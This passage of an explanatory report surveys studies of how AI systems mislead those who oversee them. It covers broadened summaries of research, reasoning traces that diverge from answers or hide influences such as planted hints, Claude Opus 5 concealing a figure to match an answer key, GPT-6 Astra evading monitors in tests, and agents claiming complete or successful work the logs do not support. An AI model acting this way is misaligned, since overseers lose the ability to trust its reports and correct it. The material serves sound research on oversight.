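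One original abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling their blood sugar. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the body mass index result, and added the word "safe".

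Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion by Peters and Chin-Yee's definition, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's number rose to 80 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries of full articles as in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors.

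These counts include some mild cases. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats counts as widening, though few readers would act differently because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged summaries against the original text without checking whether the text's own conclusion was justified. A model that copied a spun conclusion word for word would have passed their test, so an AI summary could repeat the spin that Yun's team studied and then broaden it.

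A follow-up suggests that readers may not discount the broader wording. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which leave out how many patients benefit. Lay readers took such claims to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader still. When asked how best to report a finding, 6% of the people chose the bare claim and 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time.

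Current systems still have this problem, although the most recent study examined a different task. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied long reports that AI systems wrote from many sources. For each main conclusion, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it, and a third scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence as a whole. For every system and set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong.

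The share varied widely between systems. On the biggest set of questions, it was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising research because it stayed closest to the source. That advice doesn't seem to extend to reports that combine many sources, at least when another language model does the scoring.

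### From abstracts to AI advice

The clinicians in SPIIN didn't know the author or journal of the text they judged, and many people read AI advice under similar conditions. The clinicians were specialists and had the key figures in front of them, but a favourable conclusion still affected their ratings. An overseer who sees a conclusion without figures is in some ways closer to the patients reading the news, for whom the effect was two to three times as large. None of these readers had to act on their ratings, though, so the trials don't show how many bad decisions would follow.

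Outside such a trial, a doctor knows who wrote the paper and can allow for the pressure on researchers to publish positive results. Knowing what to allow for in an AI system is harder. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to overgeneralise because the people who rate their answers in training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this.

Medical readers also have a fixed standard for judging a conclusion, because researchers are supposed to name the primary outcome in advance. Koechli and colleagues propose that editors check whether a reader can clearly find that outcome's result in the conclusion. Nobody can apply this test to the supplier memo, because the manufacturer asked whether the supplier was "safe" without saying whether the probability of failure, the audit or the delivery record should decide the matter. A summary that began with the clean audit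 would falsely reassure readers, as a spun abstract does, without breaking any rule.

A doctor who doubts an abstract can look for the full article, which is the same for every reader, though some must pay for it. The overseer of an AI system may find twelve pages that the system wrote along with its conclusion, or only a summary of its reasoning.

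## When a model's answer departs from its own reasoning

Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier example can read the model's reasoning trace as well as its advice. If the trace contains an argument for hiring a second supplier, but the advice is that the first is safe to use alone, anyone who reads both will see the contradiction.

The model might instead settle on "safe" before it writes any reasoning, perhaps because the question mentioned that the chief executive likes this supplier. This is called *post-hoc reasoning*. The trace can then agree with the advice in every detail, so comparing the two won't reveal that the model decided first.

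### Contradictions between the trace and the answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports how Anthropic tested the model, describes a contradiction in training, when the model had to find the area of a triangle. The model correctly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. It corrected the error and wrote 48 again, several times. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote, and later suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its last two lines derive 24 and then give 48 as the final answer. Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing* and had seen similar behaviour in the previous model, Opus 4.5.

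The cause was a wrong answer stored in the training data. This kind of training rewards a model when its answer matches the stored one. Anthropic traced the "48" to a pattern of internal activity that was already present while the model read the question. The model had apparently memorised 48 and gave it even after working out the right answer. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

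A later model showed less obvious departures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a task in which the model scored how likely a program was to compile. The model repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its trace but answered 0.82, with no explanation. Anthropic found such cases while reviewing summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. Most involved numerical estimates, and the change was often small. Even a small change can matter near a threshold. In the supplier example, a second supplier is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 32%, so an unexplained shift from 34% to 31% would reverse the decision.

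In another case, Opus 5 covered up the departure. A multiple-choice accounting question required it to subtract $2,400 of liabilities from $5,700 of assets, but the result, $3,300, was not among the options. The model guessed which option the answer key listed as correct, chose $3,600 and presented it as the result of the subtraction. According to its trace, it left the liabilities total out of the explanation because that figure would have exposed the inconsistency. Readers therefore had no figures to check the answer against. Anthropic's monitoring found answers at least this misleading in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs it covered.

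Researchers can also produce contradictions on purpose. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five small language models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began reasoning and found the direction in which "yes" cases differed from "no" cases. They then pushed the activity towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. When the push produced a wrong answer, they had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning.

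One model was asked to judge the statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. It repeated the premise that limes were the cheapest, then concluded that the statement was implausible. Cox and colleagues call this *non-entailment*, meaning that the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. In other cases the model invented a premise to suit its answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", which they call *confabulation*. A reader can catch the lime error by comparing the reasoning with the conclusion, but must know who Messi is to catch the other.

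In a random sample of 200 of these wrong answers, GPT-5-mini labelled 40 as non-entailment and 47 as confabulation. It judged that another 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. When it classified the answers again, it gave about four in five the same label. These figures show how models fail when someone interferes with them, not how often they fail in normal use. The researchers also kept interfering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have directly caused some of the contradictions. The same method barely changed the answers of the only model tested that had been trained to reason at length.

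### How often does a model break its own stated plan?

A more troubling contradiction would be for a model to write in its trace that it will follow the instructions and then break them in its answer. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, call this "compliant reasoning, defecting output". They looked for it by asking models to summarise documents containing claims the models rejected, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs. The prompt asked for reasoning first, then a summary of what the document claimed, true or not.

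The published percentages imply that this pattern appeared in only about six of some 5,400 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When these models misreported a document, the trace usually either argued for doing so or did not mention it. In one set of tests, 65% of Claude Sonnet's traces argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written, while 13% of GPT-4o's traces discussed matters such as structure and style and the summary changed the claim. A reader would have needed the original document to see GPT-4o's change, because the summary did not depart from any plan stated in the trace.

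A language model assigned these labels. Five people checked its labels for 100 of the summaries and agreed with it almost perfectly, but they did not check its labels for the reasoning. Models leave something out much more often than they break an explicit promise, and broken promises would still be rare in this task even if the labeling model missed several for each one it found.

### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

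To learn what a model omits from its text, researchers add something to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In a hint experiment, they add a hint that points to a wrong option, then check whether the model chooses that option and whether it mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow misleading cues without acknowledging them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they often used a hint without revealing it in their written reasoning. Reports differ on how often the models disclosed the hints they used. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, while Cox and colleagues put the rate in the same experiments below 20%.

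Young gave 498 exam questions with hints to 12 open-weight models, then checked the trace and the answer separately for mentions of the hint. Anyone can run these models and read the whole trace. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and a stolen answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint recommended.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
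|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

When a model's trace mentioned the hint, its answer left it out 63% of the time (5,820 of 9,222 cases). The share of cases with the hint mentioned only in the trace ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied by type of hint. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 59% of the time, but when the hint was a stolen answer key, they mentioned it only in the trace 63% of the time.

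Many of these omissions have an innocent explanation. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the models with the most omissions often answered with a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the answer was A, noted that the supplied key gave C, and answered "C". The reader can at least see that such an answer comes without an argument.

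An invented argument is more misleading. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which favoured one option. Its final answer was instead the hinted option, that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on their catheters. The reason given was that their urine is more dilute, an argument that did not appear in the trace. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B's trace contained a plan to omit something: "I will not explicitly state 'D is false'".

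The 55.4% is a rough figure. Young searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Traces typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so some of these words would appear by chance, but they could not appear in a one-letter answer. Some models may also have chosen the hinted option through their own error. Mentioning a hint is also a looser criterion than admitting to having used it, which may explain part of the gap between Young's 88% for traces and the much lower rates from 2025.

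A model can also leave out its uncertainty, as Claude Opus 5 did on a training puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning trace, the model cited B as the "typical answer" to such puzzles and chose it without solving this one. Its answer to the user explained that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when folded. Anthropic calls such overconfident answers the clearest concerning pattern in its review of the training data. They resemble the false claims some agents make about completed work, except that the work here was reasoning.

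Young hypothesizes that the mismatch arises because developers reward models for correct answers and not for answers that match the trace. Such training doesn't reward a model for carrying an awkward detail from the trace into the answer. The wide differences between models suggest that training could reduce the problem.

### Text written after the answer has settled

Post-hoc reasoning agrees with the model's answer, so researchers can't detect it by comparing the two. They have to examine the model's internal state or alter its written reasoning. Cox and colleagues did both. Their readings of the internal state, taken before the model wrote any reasoning, predicted its eventual answer well on most tasks. Given one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the readings usually ranked the two correctly more than 90% of the time.

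The researchers then replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed no more than 20% of the time, so the answers seldom depended on the reasoning the models had written. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed the other way, the models changed their answers in 52 to 78% of cases on one task, spotting anachronisms.

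Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed the reasoning of nine open models step by step. At each step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for possible pieces of text. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the reasoning trace yet. On average, these two signals agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

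Five automatic detectors sorted the disagreements into types and produced 168,302 detections. The number of separate steps was smaller because one step could trigger several detectors. In 58% of the detections, the trace continued while the internal signal hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret this as text written after the answer had settled.

The researchers ran two tests of whether this late text affected the answer. In the first, they substituted other text for steps that had triggered only this detector. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In the second, they cut the trace short, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut it at one of these steps than at a random step. Both results suggest that the models could have reached their answers without much of this text.

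The tests are stronger evidence than the 61.9%, because that figure relies on a crude measure of commitment. A probability of 30% is a low threshold when a question has only two options, although the results were stable for thresholds from 10 to 50%. The measure also treated the trace as having reached the correct answer as soon as that answer appeared, even if the model was only considering it.

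The two studies seem to disagree about when post-hoc reasoning is most common. Cox and colleagues could predict answers least well on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with the internal signal and the trace agreeing least where reasoning improved accuracy most. Their result depends heavily on one planning benchmark, ProsQA, where a model could appear committed to an answer at the first step and still benefit greatly from reasoning. If it had settled the answer by then, the rest of the trace should have helped little, so the signal may sometimes reflect a tentative answer that the model still needs to work through.

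### Does it matter when the model decided?

Post-hoc reasoning can fully support a conclusion, just as a proof is no weaker because the mathematician saw the answer before writing it. An overseer who can verify every step doesn't need to know when the model reached its conclusion.

Most overseers can't verify every step, so they treat a convincing analysis as a sign that the conclusion is right. Whether that makes sense depends on how the model produced the analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which reasons first writes a convincing memo for 90% of good suppliers and 30% of bad ones, because the case for a bad supplier tends to run into trouble. If good and bad suppliers are equally common, a convincing memo raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to 75%:

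0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

If a model picks its conclusion first and can argue equally well for either, it writes a convincing memo 90% of the time whichever one it picks. A convincing memo is then no evidence for its conclusion, and the manufacturer's estimate should stay at 50% after reading all twelve pages. The model may also leave out the two lost customers.

### Why outsiders find it hard to check the leading models

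These experiments require either the full trace or access to the model's internal activity, and researchers can get both from open models. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the raw traces of their leading models, so outside researchers get at most a summary of the reasoning. If researchers score how faithfully that summary reports the model's reasoning, they are judging both the model that wrote the trace and the system that summarized it.

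Suppose a reasoning trace mentions an influential hint with probability a, and the summary keeps that mention with probability k. Researchers who see only the summary will find the hint with probability a × k. If they find it in 40% of cases, the model may have mentioned it in 40% of traces, with the summariser keeping every mention, or in 80%, with the summariser dropping half. The first case would call for a change to the model and the second for a change to the summariser, but researchers couldn't tell from the 40% figure which had happened.

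A summary can also make reasoning look better than it was. A summariser could turn Opus 5's guess about the cube into "compares the options and selects B", which would remove the only sign that the model was guessing.

Even researchers who can read the full traces can get very different faithfulness scores. Young cites his own companion study, which found that the scoring method alone could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. In another of his studies, a language model that scored the traces rated professor hints as the type models disclosed least faithfully, while his keyword count found that models acknowledged this type most openly.

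Developers can study the raw traces of their own models. Anthropic had a Claude model judge how often "unfaithful thinking" occurred in about 3,200 test sessions per model. The term means that the trace would significantly surprise someone who had read only the output. Opus 5 showed significantly less of it than Opus 4.8 but more "illegible thinking", which is text that is hard for a person to follow. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models and don't give a rate for ordinary use. They also don't capture post-hoc reasoning, because a trace that matches the output wouldn't surprise the reader.

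### Are incomplete traces still useful?

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argue that traces can be highly informative even when they are unfaithful by the usual tests. Young cites their argument, and his own data support it. The trace mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in only 33%.

These rates affect how much an overseer can conclude from a text that mentions no hint. Suppose a hint influences one answer in five, and a model never mentions a hint that didn't influence it.

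| What the overseer reads | Share of influential hints it mentions | Chance of hidden influence if it mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, at Young's rate | 33% | 14% |
| Full trace, at Young's rate | 88% | 3% |
| Full trace, at the 25% rate from 2025 | 25% | 16% |

Reasoning traces are more useful for raising the suspicion that a model used a hint than for ruling it out. At Young's rate, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is reassuring. At the 25% rate, it lowers the chance that the model used one only from 20% to 16%. A trace that does mention a hint is useful at either rate, because the overseer then knows what to investigate.

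Li and colleagues also don't call long traces useless. They accept that models sometimes change course partway through harder tasks, and conclude only that a trace does not reliably show when the model formed its answer. That limitation matters less to a company scanning thousands of traces for signs of misconduct, since it can learn a lot even if it misses many cases. It matters more to a manufacturer choosing a supplier, which has only one trace to read, and that trace may omit what influenced the model's answer.

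The value of traces can also change from one model to the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, or how well someone who reads the trace can detect misbehaviour. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI said Astra-class models could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, most of which instructed the model to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

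OpenAI found no sign that the models were hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the results of Cox and colleagues on logic puzzles, where the models seemed to need the written steps. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal. In a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

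An overseer can test for some hidden influences without seeing the model's reasoning. The manufacturer could ask about the supplier several times with the chief executive's preference in the question and several times without it, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the advice changes consistently with the preference, the preference is affecting it, whatever reasons the model wrote. The test works only for influences the manufacturer thinks to vary, and it would not have revealed that Opus 4.6 had memorised the wrong answer to a geometry problem.

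## When an AI agent's report misstates its work

An agent's work is easier to check than a model's reasoning because the software that runs the agent can log every file the agent opens and every command it runs. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' final reports with such logs and often found claims that the logs did not support.

### How a report gets ahead of the record

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run some tests. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step. After dozens or hundreds of steps, the model writes a closing message to the user. It writes this message the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before, and nothing in that process ensures that each sentence matches what the log shows.

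An agent may also have seen less than its report implies. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line gave the number of files and indicated that the program had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings.

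On larger jobs, the main agent may give parts of the work to subagents, which send back their findings. The main agent may then report on work it knows only from those findings. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

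### What developers caught

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work.

Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 of the passages that Tang's team had put in that category. They traced each back to the full report and kept only cases where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims, 339 of which they could classify from the surviving records.

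| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had sent a change to the wrong repository |
| It misreported an observation | 45 | 13.3% | Fourteen items on a to-do list that had ten |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | A guess about why an audio player was silent, presented as the established cause |
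| It credited evidence to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | A fix "already on" a set of changes that developers had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

The database repair described earlier is one of 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. The agent did make the edit, so a reviewer who looked for it in the log would have found it and felt reassured.

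Many of the other false claims also came with real evidence. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it "should start normally". The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version.

An overseer needs to treat claims that the record contradicts differently from claims that it neither confirms nor contradicts. The directory listing contradicted the to-do count, so the agent could replace 14 with 10. With the silent audio player, the log didn't show which component was at fault. The agent's explanation might have been right, but checking it would have taken another test. Until someone ran that test, the accurate wording was "possible cause".

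The 69.3% may partly reflect what users notice. Users will easily notice a program that fails straight after the agent has declared it fixed, but they may never have reason to revisit a wrong explanation for a fault that has gone away. The sample also leaves out every false claim that an agent refused to admit.

### How often it happens and what it costs

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports within the study's scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the record, and 100 of those contained more than one.

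A report could be mostly accurate and still count towards the 37%, since the average report made nearly six claims that the annotators could settle. Some errors were minor. One agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. But the true share could be higher, because the total included reports with some claims that the annotators couldn't settle. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, and companies' private work may differ.

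Sorting out a misreported claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases pull these averages up. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, while one case in ten took more than half an hour. The times cover only periods when the agent was responding or running tools, so they leave out the time users spent reading, thinking and typing. But they also include time spent finishing work that the agent had wrongly reported as finished, which an accurate report would not have saved.

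Users were unhappy in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. They also had to raise most problems themselves. Of all the failures that Tang and colleagues could see being resolved, agents corrected only 3% without prompting.

### Claiming to have read everything

Studies that start from complaints miss whatever users fail to notice. Smyth and colleagues avoided this by giving agents tasks that let the researchers measure how thorough the work was. In each of five tasks, an agent had to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. Three tasks involved code, one involved mathematical proofs, and one involved a software team's backlog of work. The researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each task's files.

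The 12 models tested included Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents. Even by this standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Lack of room doesn't explain why the proprietary models skipped files, because all the files in each task fit within the amount of text those models could handle at once.

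| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, readers did not know this because the report either left the gap unmentioned or made an explicit false claim about it. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention the gap in about two-thirds of its incomplete reviews.

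These counts also limit how much a reader could trust a claim of complete coverage. Agents falsely claimed complete coverage in 409 runs and covered every file in 366. Even if all 366 of those reports claimed complete coverage, only 47% of such claims would have been true (366 / 775).

In a second experiment, requiring six of the models to use subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews, so a reader would have received fewer of them.

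The rates apply to demanding jobs. The researchers chose large, complex collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Another language model judged what each report claimed.

An agent can also read a file and still miss its defect. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of checking the one it was given.

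### Five percentages with different denominators

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. The model found 6,623 descriptions of failures, which the researchers grouped into 23 categories. Complaints that an agent had reported actions it never took made up 10.3% of these descriptions, fewer than complaints that agents ran on without making progress (15.4%) or ignored instructions (13.0%).

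The researchers warn against reading these shares as frequencies. In their survey of 73 experienced users, how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of the users had experienced it. Users tended to rate failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice, and misreported actions were among the failures rated high on both. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many were imagining a failure they had never experienced.

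| Study | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% had an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.3% overstated success | Classified claims that agents had admitted or corrected |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% involved misreported work | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% hid or denied the gap | Incomplete file reviews |
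| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% were about actions never taken | Failures described on Reddit |

Only the first figure estimates how often ordinary work reports contain an unfaithful claim, and it covers one collection of coding sessions.

Trends in these shares can also be misleading. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of failures between February 2025 and April 2026, while failures of all kinds became less frequent. In an invented example, users see 100 failures per thousand messages in one year, including 20 misreports, and 60 per thousand the next year, including 15 misreports. The share of failures that are misreports rises from 20% to 25%, even though misreports fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

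### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program, a person or another model scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grader who reads the agent's final report without checking the log may give a confident account of unfinished work the same score as finished work, and a higher score than a report that admits the work is unfinished.

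Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research) describes models that skipped the difficult parts of a large job and then presented a long list of what they had done. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. Greenblatt argues that the main cause of this overselling is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. The essay draws mostly on personal experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually hard work, and Greenblatt expects fewer such problems in routine programming.

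Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Smyth and colleagues do too, but they also suggest that training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing a job from reporting it done. Better graders would help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, training needs to include tasks on which models are tempted to stop early.

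Researchers have tested parts of the first account. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulates the output of tools learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy. They also cite a test in which judges were harder to fool, and persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

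OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI has blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left reviews incomplete, they still hid or denied it in 93.6% of cases. That doesn't show that the remedy failed, because nobody ran the same reviews on a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it.

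The experiments show that training can produce persuasive but inaccurate text. Training may also explain the coding agents' false reports, but this is a conjecture, since Yang, Tang and Smyth's teams all studied agents that had already been trained. Testing it would require training the same agent with and without a reward for accurate reporting.

### Research reports that go beyond their sources

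Many agents now search the web and write long reports with citations, which resemble advice more closely than a coding report does. Singha Roy and colleagues found materially overstated conclusions from every system they tested, and they describe how the overstatement arises. One agent cited three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run, then concluded that together they would let enormous models run without becoming much slower, though none of the evidence covered all three in combination. Another wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the evidence showed only that the method reduces it.

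The agents often cited documents they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents cited in its reports and otherwise relied on search extracts, typically about 600 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. To test whether reading more would help, the researchers then gave the models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions materially overstated | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
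|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

This is better evidence about a cause than anyone has for the coding reports, because the researchers changed the conditions and measured the result. The measured rates of overstatement are less certain, because a person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the language model's judgments that a conclusion was materially overstated.

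Reading only part of an article is a particular problem if that part is the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strong the claims were in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

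Findings can also lose their support as they pass from one agent to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made errors in at most 15% of sampled sentences, but a component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not fully support. The rest were citation errors, which make a claim harder to check but do not necessarily make it false.

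A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations by 14 models. Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77% of the time. Models allowed to search longer did worse. When the limit on tool use rose from 2 steps to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

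The scoring was strict because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78 to 94%. That benchmark tested different systems with a different method, so the gap doesn't show that citations have become less accurate.

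### Advice that nobody can test

The developer with the missing tables restarted a server and found that the report was false. An official adopting a policy, a doctor choosing a treatment or an investor buying a share has no equivalent test to run before acting, and the outcome may take years to appear.

The findings about code apply best to an agent's claims about what it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks that Smyth and colleagues set, and attempted only the proofs and the backlog. It skipped files in all 40 of those runs and hid or denied doing so in 34. If an agent told the manufacturer that it had read every letter from the supplier's former customers, someone could check that claim against a log, just as they could for code. They could also read the letters to see whether they support the memo. But neither check would establish that the supplier is safe.

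An overseer can still ask what kind of evidence a conclusion would need. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts three medical claims: that an AI system proposed a testable mechanism, that the mechanism establishes a general principle of disease, and that the system discovered a clinically validated therapy. A reader who knows nothing about the disease can reject the last claim if the system only searched papers and proposed a mechanism, because clinical validation requires trials in patients.

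Few studies measure how often such advice goes beyond the evidence. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), researchers had AI agents write 100 reports on companies' shares, which typically included investment recommendations. They verified that nearly all the citations met a cut-off date. That check can't show whether a recommendation to buy followed from the evidence.

Greenblatt's account implies that overselling should be worse in these fields, because graders find the work harder to check during training. Yang and colleagues' method would probably find few cases there, since it depends on a user noticing the error and objecting. If the motors never arrive, the manufacturer may object a year later, but even then it couldn't easily tell whether the analysis was bad or the 35% estimate was sound and the outcome was bad luck.

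## What people do when the reasoning is put in front of them

A manufacturer who can't test a supplier until the motors are due can still ask to see the reasoning behind the advice. In the earlier formula for the catch rate, asking raises r, the chance that the overseer opens the analysis. A higher r helps only if people notice more faults with the analysis open (d) than from the summary or conclusion alone (s). Researchers have compared the two by giving some people only an answer and others the same answer with its reasoning.

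### One answer, five presentations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems. For each problem, they saw an AI answer and judged whether it was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, so they had some reason to read carefully.

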